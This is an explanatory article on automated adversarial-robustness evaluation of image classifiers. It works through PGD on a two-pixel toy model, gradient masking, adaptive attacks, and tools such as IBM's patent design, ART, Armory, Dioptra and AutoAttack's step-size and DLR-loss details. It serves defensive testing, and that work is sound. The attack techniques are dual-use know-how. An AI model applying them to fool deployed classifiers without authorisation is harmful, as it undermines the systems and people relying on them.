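# Automated pipelines for evaluating the adversarial robustness of machine learning models

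## What does a robustness evaluation measure, and why automate it?

An automated robustness evaluation pipeline is software that attacks a trained machine learning model and reports how often the attacks succeed. Most of these pipelines test image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixels as input and output a label such as "cat" or "lorry". A good classifier correctly labels nearly every picture in an ordinary test set, but anyone with access to the network's internals can usually change the label it gives one of those pictures by shifting the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The shifted picture is an *adversarial example*, an input changed within stated limits so that the model gives a wrong output. A robustness evaluation tries to measure how well a model resists such inputs.

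NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the problem of adversarial robustness to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, followed by attacks on spam filters in 2004 and on neural networks in 2013. The problem is still open. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider even the "toy" problem of resisting tiny pixel changes largely unsolved.

### The attacker's problem

A claim of robustness means little without a *threat model*, which states what the attacker knows, wants and may change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one the claim would be either impossible or trivial to refute.

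Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for a picture and $y$ for its correct label. The attacker has to find an $x'$ with

$$d(x, x') \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne y.$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two pictures, and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance the threat model permits. The usual choice for $d$ is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any one pixel value. A typical limit is 8/255, which means the attacker may raise or lower each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The $\ell_2$ norm, also common, is the straight-line distance over all pixels together, so a big change in one corner leaves less room for changes elsewhere.

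Such limits assume that so small a change cannot turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so a changed label must be the model's mistake. Real attackers do not keep to these limits. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using any mathematics. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness to small changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they defend testing for it because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones too.

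Most evaluations assume a *white-box* attacker, who can read the model's architecture, weights and gradients. A *black-box* attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The white-box assumption deliberately favors the attacker, in line with a rule security engineers follow called Kerckhoffs' principle, which says that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse is not always true.

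### A two-pixel attack

Trying every permitted $x'$ is infeasible. An image from CIFAR-10, the small-image dataset behind most of the figures in this field, consists of 3,072 numbers. With up to 17 permitted values for each, the number of candidates has more than 3,700 digits. Attackers therefore search using the *loss*, a number that is large when the model does badly. The standard choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The attack chooses the direction of the adjustment using the *gradient*, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel's value rises.

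Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their work around an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which has since become the standard one. Each step computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$, the projection, pulls any pixel that has strayed beyond the limit back to it.

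Suppose a picture has two pixels, $x = (0.60, 0.50)$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and its correct label is "cat". The classifier computes two scores, $12x_1$ for cat and $8x_2 + 2.7$ for dog, and outputs the label with the higher score. Here the scores are 7.2 and 6.7. The softmax function, the usual way to convert scores into probabilities, gives cat a probability of 62%, so the loss is 0.474. The attacker may move each pixel by at most 0.03 and takes steps of 0.02.

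*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the general formula for the gradient of the cross-entropy. Here, the gradient is $-0.38 \times 12 \approx -4.5$ for the first pixel and $0.38 \times 8 \approx 3.0$ for the second, so the loss rises if the first pixel gets darker and the second brighter. PGD keeps only the signs and moves both pixels by the full 0.02.

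| Step | Picture | Cat score | Dog score | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.60, 0.50) | 7.20 | 6.70 | 0.474 | cat |
| 1 | (0.58, 0.52) | 6.96 | 6.86 | 0.644 | cat |
| 2 | (0.57, 0.53) | 6.84 | 6.94 | 0.744 | dog |

The second step alone would have ended out of bounds at (0.56, 0.54), but the projection brought it back to (0.57, 0.53), which was enough. In this toy example the gradient points the same way everywhere, so one large step would have worked as well. In a real network the direction changes along the way, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each attack needed to converge.

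### Why the score is a ceiling

An evaluation repeats the attack for every picture in a test set. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that no attack in the evaluation makes it misclassify. If a model labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly and the attacks make it mislabel 350 of those, its robust accuracy is 55%.

People care about a different quantity, the share of pictures for which no adversarial example exists. The 350 broken pictures have adversarial examples, since anyone can feed the altered picture to the model and check the label. The other 550 may have none, or the attack may have been too weak to find them. The true share is therefore at most 55%, and adding attacks can lower the measured share but never raise it.

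The ceiling can be far too high. If we multiply both scores in the two-pixel classifier by 1,000, the higher score stays higher, so the new classifier labels every picture as the old one did and (0.57, 0.53) still fools it. But cat's lead at the starting picture is now 500 instead of 0.5. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, the probability of cat rounds to exactly 1 and that of dog to exactly 0, and every entry of the computed gradient is zero. Every PGD step then has length zero, so PGD returns the original picture and the model looks robust on that input. Croce and Hein identify the same effect as a source of inflated scores on real networks.

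PGD is usually better than that. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few images. The final losses were close together with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. This is good evidence for the networks they tried, which had informative gradients, but it doesn't apply to models altered to defeat attacks, which most need evaluating.

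*Certified robustness* approaches the true figure from below. A certification method proves, for a given picture, that no adversarial example exists within $\epsilon$, so that

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{true robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for the same model, and the certified figure is lower at every attack strength tested, as it should be. Certification comes with a large loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports a network with 35.84% certified accuracy and only 53.69% accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists a network without a certificate at 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered pictures. The 39-point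 gap between the certified accuracy of the first network and the accuracy under attack of the second doesn't measure the uncertainty about either one. Part of the gap exists because the certified network had to be simple enough for a proof to handle. As Carlini and colleagues point out, the proofs also cover only the pictures they were run on.

### Defences, and what they do to attacks

Sinn, Buesser and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, an IBM patent application for a pipeline of this kind, sort defences into five families. Input preprocessing filters the picture before it reaches the classifier, in the hope of washing out the attacker's changes. Ensembles replace the single classifier with several. Randomisation brings chance into the computation, for instance by cropping, rotating or adding noise to each picture at random, so that the attacker cannot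 know in advance exactly what the model will compute. Detection adds a test that sorts inputs into adversarial and harmless. Robust training (the application calls it model hardening) changes the classifier itself, most often through adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

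The inner maximum is the attack, over the set $S$ of permitted changes, and the outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights $\theta$.

Sinn and colleagues report that the first four families have failed against attackers who know the defence, and that only robust training has produced methods that withstand them. The record of adversarial training is fairly strong. Mądry and colleagues claimed 46% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network against their strongest attack, and a year later Athalye and colleagues could not reduce it below 47%. Adversarial training has drawbacks, though. On unaltered pictures, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* at 8/255 average 5.85 percentage points lower accuracy than the best ordinary model. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training also scales poorly with model size and does not carry over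 from one threat model to another.

The other families very often looked good at first because of *gradient masking*, a property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attacker without removing its adversarial examples. The two-pixel classifier with the inflated scores is an example. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways defences cause gradient masking. An operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding, breaks the gradient; random choices make it differ between runs; and a very long computation can make it vanish or explode. Some researchers mask gradients on purpose, while others do it by accident and mistake PGD's failure for evidence that their defence works.

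The remedy is an *adaptive attack*, designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive. Standard PGD fails against the inflated classifier even with full access to it, whereas an attacker who notices the factor of 1,000 can divide it out and succeed in two steps. Adapting an attack to a real defence takes more ingenuity, but some techniques have become standard. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) replaces a defence's non-differentiable parts with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients, and EOT (expectation over transformation) averages gradients over a defence's random choices.

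### The case for automation

Evaluating robustness by hand is slow. According to Carlini and colleagues, when Athalye and colleagues attacked the defences from one 2018 conference, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as evaluating their security. The work also depends heavily on who does it. The inventors of a new defence normally evaluate it themselves, so they have to try in earnest to break something they have just worked hard to build. Nothing alerts them if they make a mistake, because an attack with a bug produces the same result as a working attack on a robust model.

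*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have got past more than 50 defences from leading venues. Croce and Hein found that evaluations could be bad even when papers tried to follow the published guidelines, and they blamed the lack of a protocol that works without fresh tuning for every defence. They then built AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no such tuning. On more than 50 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases.

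Automation also makes it easier for others to check a developer's robustness tests. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of AI Models* (Chen, 2021), a set of IBM slides, assigns adaptive white-box testing to the model's developer, non-adaptive testing to an outside inspector and black-box testing to the end user. The developer therefore has both the best access and the most to gain from a high score. A shared program leaves the developer fewer undisclosed choices about step sizes and stopping points, and a second party with the same model can run it again, though the developer's interest in a high score remains. Scale is another reason to automate. Sinn and colleagues expect robustness tests to become a routine part of software security assessments, and argue that a few specialists could not then do them all by hand.

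### The case against

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, state that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They circumvented all thirteen of the defences they examined. This is a problem for any standard procedure, because nearly all thirteen had already been evaluated with adaptive attacks. The original evaluators had commonly reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without asking what the new defence did differently. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen. Carlini and colleagues had explained why a year earlier. Researchers develop and tune every existing attack against existing defences, so its default settings may do badly against a new one. They included a checklist for evaluators but warned against following it blindly.

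Standard tests are also reliable partly because they exclude difficult cases. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* notes that the public leaderboards, which run every model through the same attacks, prohibited defences with random or non-differentiable parts because these are hard to evaluate. That rule is sensible for a leaderboard, but a company that has to assess every model it receives cannot adopt it. A fault in a shared tool also affects every evaluation that relies on it, whereas a bug in one researcher's own code affects only one paper. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) raises this concern about tests that may eventually be used to support compliance with the European AI Act, since any certification based on flawed tools may be invalid.

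The two camps disagree only about high robustness scores. An adversarial example is equally valid whether software or an expert finds it, so an automated evaluation that breaks a model shows that the model is not robust under that threat model. Croce and Hein offer their suite as a minimal test for a new defence and say that it is not the ultimate attack.

They also concern fixed procedures. Tramèr and colleagues say they needed no new techniques, only a good choice of known ones. They contributed judgement by reading each defence, guessing which component mattered, writing a loss function to target it, and revising the guess when the attack stalled. Sinn and colleagues propose automating even this, with a program that diagnoses a failing attack and adjusts the gradients, the loss or the optimiser before trying again. A pipeline without this judgement can still catch mistakes people have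 made before, and the evidence from those 50 models suggests that most mistakes are of this kind.

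## What are the parts of an automated pipeline, and what does each do?

Sinn and colleagues' proposed program, which diagnoses and repairs failing attacks, is the fullest written design for an automated pipeline. IBM filed the patent application in September 2020, and the US patent office published it in March 2022. According to Patent Leaderboard's *Hessel Tuinhof*, a list of one inventor's patents, the office granted it on 4 March 2025 as number 12,242,613. Claims often change before a grant, so the claim numbers below are those of the published application.

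Sinn and colleagues' application describes a design but reports no experiments, success rates or running times, so it doesn't show whether the system works. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke by hand the same year would have made a good test. The application is still useful because it splits an expert's work into separate jobs, and the tools people use automate only some of those jobs.

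### Inputs and outputs

The user supplies a trained model, training and test data, an attack objective, a threat model and, optionally, settings (hyperparameters) such as the number of steps and the step size. The attack objective defines success. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong label. Many researchers count the objective as part of the threat model, but the application lists it separately.

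Although the evaluation doesn't train the model, training data is included, presumably because the application assumes an attacker who has it too. Such an attacker can carry out a transfer attack by training a similar model, computing adversarial examples on it and trying them on the target.

The hyperparameters are optional because the software is supposed to find good ones itself. It outputs the adversarial examples, an evaluation summary, the loss function and optimiser it chose, and an altered copy of the model. An engineer who doubts the score can therefore rerun or try to improve the attack that produced it.

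### The control loop

Five components do the work. Sinn and colleagues write "adversarial operation" for attack throughout, but otherwise the names are fairly descriptive.

| Component | When it runs | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient unmasker | The model masks its gradients | Parts of the model |
| Loss function composer | A higher loss does not bring success closer, or the loss is hard to maximise | The loss |
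| Meta-optimiser | The attack does not converge | The search method and its settings |
| Attack evaluator | At each diagnosis and at the end | Nothing; it runs attacks |
| Reasoner | Throughout | Which component runs next |

The evaluator starts with a set of diagnostic attacks, some gradient-based and some not. The reasoner then runs three checks in a fixed order. The two-pixel classifier from the previous section can fail each of them. It computes $12x_1$ for cat and $8x_2 + 2.7$ for dog. The picture is $(0.60, 0.50)$, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.03, and $(0.57, 0.53)$ is an adversarial example.

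The reasoner checks whether the model masks its gradients. Suppose the developer has multiplied both scores by 1,000, so that the computed gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. The reasoner detects the zeros and calls the gradient unmasker, passing it any available information about the type of masking and the current loss.

The unmasker treats the model as a graph of operations. Each node has a forward function, which computes its output, and a backward function, which passes gradients back towards the input. The unmasker searches for the node that spoils the gradient, by brute force or with a smarter search, and tries to repair it. It can remove the node, replace its backward function using BPDA, or rewrite the input in terms of other variables so that the gradient no longer has to pass through that node. In the toy model, it could remove the multiplication. Finally, the unmasker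 sends the reasoner a log of the faults it found, the repairs it made and the parts it could not fix.

The application gives little detail on how the search would identify the node causing the problem. A node that returns zeros or undefined values is easy to spot, but a gradient made of ordinary-looking numbers that point in a useless direction is much harder to trace, because every node may look normal.

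**Does a higher loss bring the attack closer to its objective?** An attack on the original classifier, without the factor of 1,000, could use the dog score alone as its loss. Only the second pixel affects that score. The attack raises the pixel to 0.53, which gives a dog score of 6.94, the highest the threat model permits. The cat score is still 7.20, so the label is still "cat". The attack fails even though it has maximized its loss and an adversarial example exists.

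In this situation the reasoner calls the loss function composer. The composer can fix the problem by using the dog score minus the cat score, which makes the attack move both pixels and reach $(0.57, 0.53)$. It can also try other standard families of loss, or compute the loss from the raw scores or an inner layer instead of the softmax probabilities. If the model makes random choices, the composer can average the loss over them, as in EOT. Most ambitiously, it can build new loss functions by evolutionary search, in which a program randomly varies a formula and keeps the versions that work best.

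The composer overlaps with the unmasker. A loss based on raw scores would also have worked around the multiplication by 1,000, since the softmax rounded the probabilities to 1 and 0. Real faults will often have more than one possible repair, and the application gives no rule for choosing among them.

**Does the attack converge?** An attack with a sensible loss can still stop too early. After ten steps of only 0.001, it ends at $(0.59, 0.51)$, where cat still leads by 7.08 to 6.78 and the loss is still rising. With the same step size, the label changes at step 26. The meta-optimiser can respond by changing the number or length of the steps, or by switching to a different optimiser or a gradient-free search.

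The checks run in a sensible order, because the composer needs usable gradients and there is little point in helping an attack converge on a loss that misdirects it. Repairing one fault can expose another, so the reasoner may call the same component several times. The flowchart reaches the final evaluation only when all three checks pass. The application sets no limit on the number of rounds, but a working system would need one because some models will have faults that the software can't repair. The inventors evidently expected some runs to end with a fault still in place, since the summary is supposed to list unresolved problems.

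In their general discussion of adaptive attacks, Sinn and colleagues also mention that an attack may pursue its objective ineffectively, a problem missing from the flowchart. On a dataset with ten labels, for example, an attacker who wants any wrong label can run nine targeted attacks, one for each wrong label, and keep whichever succeeds. As described, the meta-optimiser can adjust the objective, so it could use this tactic, but no check in the loop prompts it to do so.

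For the final evaluation, the evaluator runs the repaired attack and pools its adversarial examples with those from the diagnostic attacks, so even a crude random search run only to detect gradient masking can lower the score.

### The modified model is not a safer model

Claim 1 covers "generating a modified machine learning model", which the pipeline uses as a tool for attacking the original. Sinn and colleagues write that the system modifies the model to prevent gradient masking and the inflated scores it causes, not to increase robustness. The modified model therefore should not be deployed as a more secure replacement.

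The kind of modification affects what a successful attack proves. If the unmasker replaces only a node's backward function, the model's output stays the same for every input, so any picture that fools the modified model also fools the original. Removing a node can change the output. For example, if a defence compresses each picture before classifying it and the unmasker removes the compression, the attack will find pictures that fool the bare classifier, but the compression may undo some of those changes in the original model. The modified model is then a surrogate, and somebody has to check its adversarial examples on the original before they count as successful attacks.

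The application doesn't mention this check. Its final evaluation uses the model with unmasked gradients, so a programmer who followed it literally could count pictures as successful attacks even though the original model classifies them correctly. The pipeline could then report a model as weaker than it is, and the score would no longer be a ceiling on the true robust accuracy. The check takes one extra pass through the original model for each adversarial example, so there is no good reason to leave it out.

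Claim 2 says that the system applies defences in response to the attacks, but none of the five components applies a defence, and the description repeats the claim's wording without explaining it. The design as described evaluates a model whose defences are already part of the graph, so a user would have to submit the model once with a defence and once without it to compare the two.

### Can the pipeline change the threat model?

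The application is inconsistent about whether the threat model and test data can be adjusted. Claim 5 covers adjusting both, along with the objective and the hyperparameters, and a passage near the end of the description repeats this. But in describing the optimisation component, Sinn and colleagues say that the threat model "is fixed and may not be modified". They say the test data is also fixed, except that adversarial examples replace the original pictures.

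Scoring requires the second version. In the two-pixel classifier, cat starts with a lead of 0.5, and an attacker who moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the best direction cuts that lead by $20\epsilon$, so the label changes only if $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.025. The attacker can change the label at a limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), but no adversarial example exists at 4/255 (about 0.016). If a pipeline switched from the larger limit to the smaller one during an evaluation, the same model would go from failing to passing.

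Changing the test data can do the same. The model from the previous section had a robust accuracy of 55% on 1,000 pictures. If someone removes 200 of the pictures on which the attacks fooled it, the model still classifies 550 of the remaining 800 correctly under attack, and its score rises to 69%. The design makes such changes more harmful because it also ranks each model against all those it evaluated before. A model that scored 69% on the easier set could rank above one that scored 60% on the full set, and the ranking would not show which is more robust.

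The application can be read as allowing diagnostic attacks outside the specified threat model, since it requires only the *final* evaluation to stay within it. Some diagnoses have to go outside it. One raises $\epsilon$ until the attacker can change almost anything, to check that accuracy falls to the level of guessing. This does no harm as long as the results don't count toward the score. But the design pools the adversarial examples from diagnostic attacks with the final ones, so an implementation would have to discard every example that exceeds the original limit.

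Users may also have good reason to change the threat model, for instance if they set the limit wrongly at the start. The application gives them one interface for changing the settings of a running evaluation and another for starting a new evaluation from the partial inputs of an old one. Either is fine if the pipeline treats the result as a new score under a new threat model. It should not overwrite the old score or rank the two together.

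### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The best-known working software in this area, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), is a library, so the user must supply the control loop. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* describes ART as an open-source project that IBM started and then donated to the Linux Foundation's AI foundation. ART covers four threats: evasion, which is its term for adversarial examples; poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data; extraction, in which the attacker copies a model by querying it; and inference, in which the attacker learns private facts about the training data.

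ART's main contribution is a common interface to models built in different machine learning frameworks, each of which has its own commands for computing predictions and gradients. ART puts each model inside a wrapper, called an estimator, that accepts the same commands whatever the framework. In principle, 40 attacks and five wrappers can then cover five frameworks, which would otherwise require 200 separate programs, one for each pairing of attack and framework. ART also has a wrapper for black-box models, which provides predictions but no gradients.

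The principle doesn't hold perfectly. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation lists more than 50 evasion attacks, but several are the same attack rewritten for another framework. PGD alone has separate versions for PyTorch, TensorFlow and NumPy.

ART puts defences in their own modules, sorted by where they act. Preprocessors (such as JPEG compression), trainers and detectors cover three of the families from the previous section. ART also has postprocessors, which change the model's output. A user can add a defence to a wrapped model and run an attack on the combination without rewriting the model, the defence or the attack.

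ART provides ready-made versions of some of the repairs in IBM's patent application. It includes EOT modules for random rotation, cropping, noise and other changes, and many attacks that need no gradients. Its module list contains nothing like the reasoner, so the user has to pick an attack, look at the result, work out whether a failure means the model is robust or the attack is broken, and choose what to try next.

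pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, which tracks Python packages, gave version 1.20.1 of July 2025 as the latest in June 2026. The documentation can lag behind the code. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* records that the previous version dropped support for MXNet and the first version of TensorFlow, both of which the documentation still lists, and Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a security flaw in the part of ART that loads models for one kind of automated pipeline.

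### Armory and the GARD programme

Armory builds on ART's parts to run repeatable evaluations. It came out of Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme responded to two problems: existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and researchers often evaluated them with simplistic measures that might have little to do with security. DARPA wanted defences against broad categories of attack and a testbed that would try them in realistic scenarios.

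Researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google took part. DARPA credits them with Armory and ART, as well as a dataset of photographs that contain printed adversarial patches and a Google collection of "test dummies". The dummies are sample defences, each built on a common idea, that people can study for practice.

A user starts an Armory evaluation with a single command and the path to a configuration file. According to the overview of Armory, the program then launches a Docker container, an isolated environment that includes the software the evaluation needs. The run therefore depends less on what is installed on the user's machine. Armory runs the evaluation, saves the results to an output folder and removes the container. Its attacks and defences all follow ART's interface, so they are interchangeable.

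The configuration file is written in JSON, a text format made of named fields that can contain further fields. For a basic test on CIFAR-10, the file has to settle the following:

- the container, which depends on the machine learning framework
- the scenario, in this case image classification
- the model and the dataset, which can come from Armory's own collection or from an outside repository
- the attack and its settings
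- the defence, if there is one

Another block, `user_init`, lets users run their own code before the scenario loads, for example to add a new metric or control the random numbers that an evaluation uses. In the example in Armory's *Scenarios*, `module` states where to find the code, `name` identifies the function to call, and `kwargs` holds the settings for that function. If the user leaves `name` empty, Armory loads the code without calling a function.

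The scenario specifies the threat model. For image classification, the attacker can aim for any wrong label or a particular one, using black-box, white-box or adaptive attacks. The scenario measures accuracy overall and for each class, the size of the changes to the image, and the computation used by the attack and the defence. The baseline defence is JPEG compression.

Other scenarios have threat models that a limit on pixel changes could not express. In one, the model tracks a pedestrian through 20 simulated videos. Each frame contains a green screen, and the attacker may change only the area it covers. Armory renders the attacker's pattern under the scene's lighting so that it looks like a printed poster. It then scores the model by how well the predicted position overlaps with the pedestrian's real one. In a speech recognition scenario, the attacker can try to make the model produce a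 transcript that contradicts what the speaker said but has very few wrong words.

A configuration file records what someone tested, so other people can run it and expect closely similar results, or change one block and see what difference it makes. But changing only the defence doesn't test it fairly. If a user adds JPEG compression and leaves the attack as it was, a higher score may show only that the old attack doesn't suit the new model. The attack block usually has to change too, and Armory users have to know how to change it. If the file specified standard PGD for the classifier with scores multiplied by 1,000, Armory would report the picture as robust, and anyone who repeated the run would get the same wrong answer.

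Armory's scenario pages carry no update later than October 2022, and much of GARD's work on realistic threat models dates from that period.

### Dioptra

NIST has built a comparable platform called Dioptra and released version 1.0.0 in July 2024. Dioptra's modular design lets researchers easily swap datasets, models, attacks and defences, according to Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues (2021) in *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation*. SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* reports that NIST originally built Dioptra to measure attacks on image classifiers, and that version 1.0.0 has a web interface for users with different levels of skill.

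The US Department of Commerce's *Dioptra Test Platform* links Dioptra to the "Measure" function of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a set of guidelines for organisations that build or use AI. It says that Dioptra helps these organisations assess, analyse and track the risks they have identified. Dioptra also has a REST API, a standard way for other programs to send it requests over a network. A company could in principle use this to start a robustness test whenever its developers finish a new version of a model.

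| | What it is | How an evaluation starts | Who adapts a failing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's design | A patent without reported experiments | The user submits a model, data, an objective and a threat model | The software |
| ART | A Python library | The user writes a program | The user |
| Armory | A testbed built on ART | The user runs a configuration file | The user |
| Dioptra | A test platform with a web interface | The user sets up an experiment from interchangeable parts | The user |

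## How does a fixed suite of attacks run without tuning?

ART, Armory and Dioptra leave the user to choose the attacks and their settings, and a bad choice can make a model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack, a suite that Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model. The user supplies the model, some labelled test pictures and a limit $\epsilon$.

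| Attack | What it uses | Runs per picture | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Gradients | 1 | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss | Gradients | 9, one per target label | 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | Gradients | 9, one per target label | 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Output scores only | 1 | 5,000 queries |

The setting that most needs to vary between models is the step size, and Auto-PGD adjusts it during the run by a fixed rule.

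### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD uses one fixed step size, which the evaluator has to guess. If the steps are too long, the attack jumps back and forth over the best point, and if they are too short, it runs out of steps before reaching it. Croce and Hein tried three step sizes, each with and without momentum, on 43 models and found that the best version varied from model to model. Extra steps didn't make up for a bad choice, because the loss usually levelled off after a few iterations.

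Auto-PGD computes each new picture in two stages:

$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \eta^k\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^k, y))\right)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\right)$$

The first line is a PGD step of size $\eta^k$. The second goes three quarters of the way to that point and adds a quarter of the previous move. This last term is the momentum, which keeps the attack from changing direction too abruptly. (Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the gradient scaled to length 1 replaces its sign.)

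The step size starts at $2\epsilon$, the full width of the permitted range. In the two-pixel classifier, where $\epsilon$ is 0.03, the first step moves the picture from $(0.60, 0.50)$ to $(0.54, 0.56)$, and the projection brings it back to $(0.57, 0.53)$, which is already an adversarial example. One step is rarely enough against a real network, but with steps this long the attack searches widely separated parts of the permitted region before it concentrates on one.

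The software decides at certain checkpoints whether to halve the step size. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later gap between checkpoints is shorter than the one before by 3% of the total number of steps, until the gap reaches its minimum of 6%. With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step size halves if either of these conditions holds:

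1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition catches cycles. Suppose the loss rises slightly on three steps, falls back to where it started on the fourth, and then repeats the pattern. Exactly 75% of the steps raise the loss, so the first condition doesn't apply, but the attack makes no overall progress. After each halving, the attack restarts from the best point it has found. If it halves the step at every opportunity, the last steps have size $\epsilon/64$.

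The checkpoints are set as fractions of the step budget, so a run of 1,000 steps explores for ten times as long as a run of 100 before it settles. In Croce and Hein's experiments, the loss rose more slowly in longer runs but ended higher.

With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six ordinary versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 models. It lost mainly on models where a fixed step of $2\epsilon$ worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these models have masked gradients, so a nearly random search with huge steps does better than one that follows the gradient carefully. On average, Auto-PGD left 54.00% robust accuracy, only slightly below the 54.84% left by the best single version of PGD. Switching Auto-PGD to a different loss lowered the average much further, to 48.53%.

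### The DLR loss

Write $z_i$ for the logit of label $i$ (its score before the softmax), $p_i$ for its probability and $y$ for the correct label. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

If three labels have logits 5, 3 and 1, and the first label is correct, their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The three logit gradients then have weights of −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016, which give the attacker a usable direction.

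Multiplying the logits by 100 lowers the second label's probability to about $e^{-200}$ and the third's even further. As in the two-pixel classifier with inflated scores, the computer rounds both to 0 and the first label's probability to 1. All three weights are then zero, so the gradient is zero too.

Croce and Hein's replacement is the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

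where $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third highest. For logits 5, 3 and 1, this is $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$. For 500, 300 and 100, it is $-(500-300)/(500-100)$, which is still −0.5. A common factor cancels in the ratio, and a constant added to every logit cancels in the differences. Since the loss is unchanged at every picture, its gradient is unchanged too. The loss becomes positive only when the model gives a wrong label.

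The denominator uses the third-highest logit because using the second-highest would make it equal to the numerator for every correctly classified picture. The loss would then be −1 for all of those pictures, and its gradient would again be zero.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which tries to push the logit of a chosen label $t$ above that of the correct one:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}.$$

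The denominator of the targeted loss averages the third- and fourth-highest logits because the loss would otherwise be constant whenever the target ranked third. The original loss needs at least three labels and the targeted version at least four, so neither works on the two-label toy classifier.

The targets are the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the unaltered picture. Nine targeted runs take longer than one untargeted run, but they reduced accuracy further than untargeted runs with five restarts in 35 of 36 comparisons. These comparisons covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 labels) and ImageNet (larger photographs with 1,000 labels). On one CIFAR-10 model, the difference was 12 points.

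The vanishing gradient also occurs in practice. A CIFAR-10 network published by Atzmon and colleagues in 2019 classifies 81.30% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy only drops to 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, so it looks almost invulnerable, but the same attack with the targeted DLR loss lowers it to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant before running PGD with cross-entropy also exposed the problem, but a user would have to suspect the problem before trying this.

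Cross-entropy stays in the suite partly because it works best on models that make random choices. An attack using it keeps lowering the probability of the correct label after the model's prediction has changed. This moves the image further past the boundary between labels, where a random fluctuation is less likely to undo the attack.

### FAB and Square Attack

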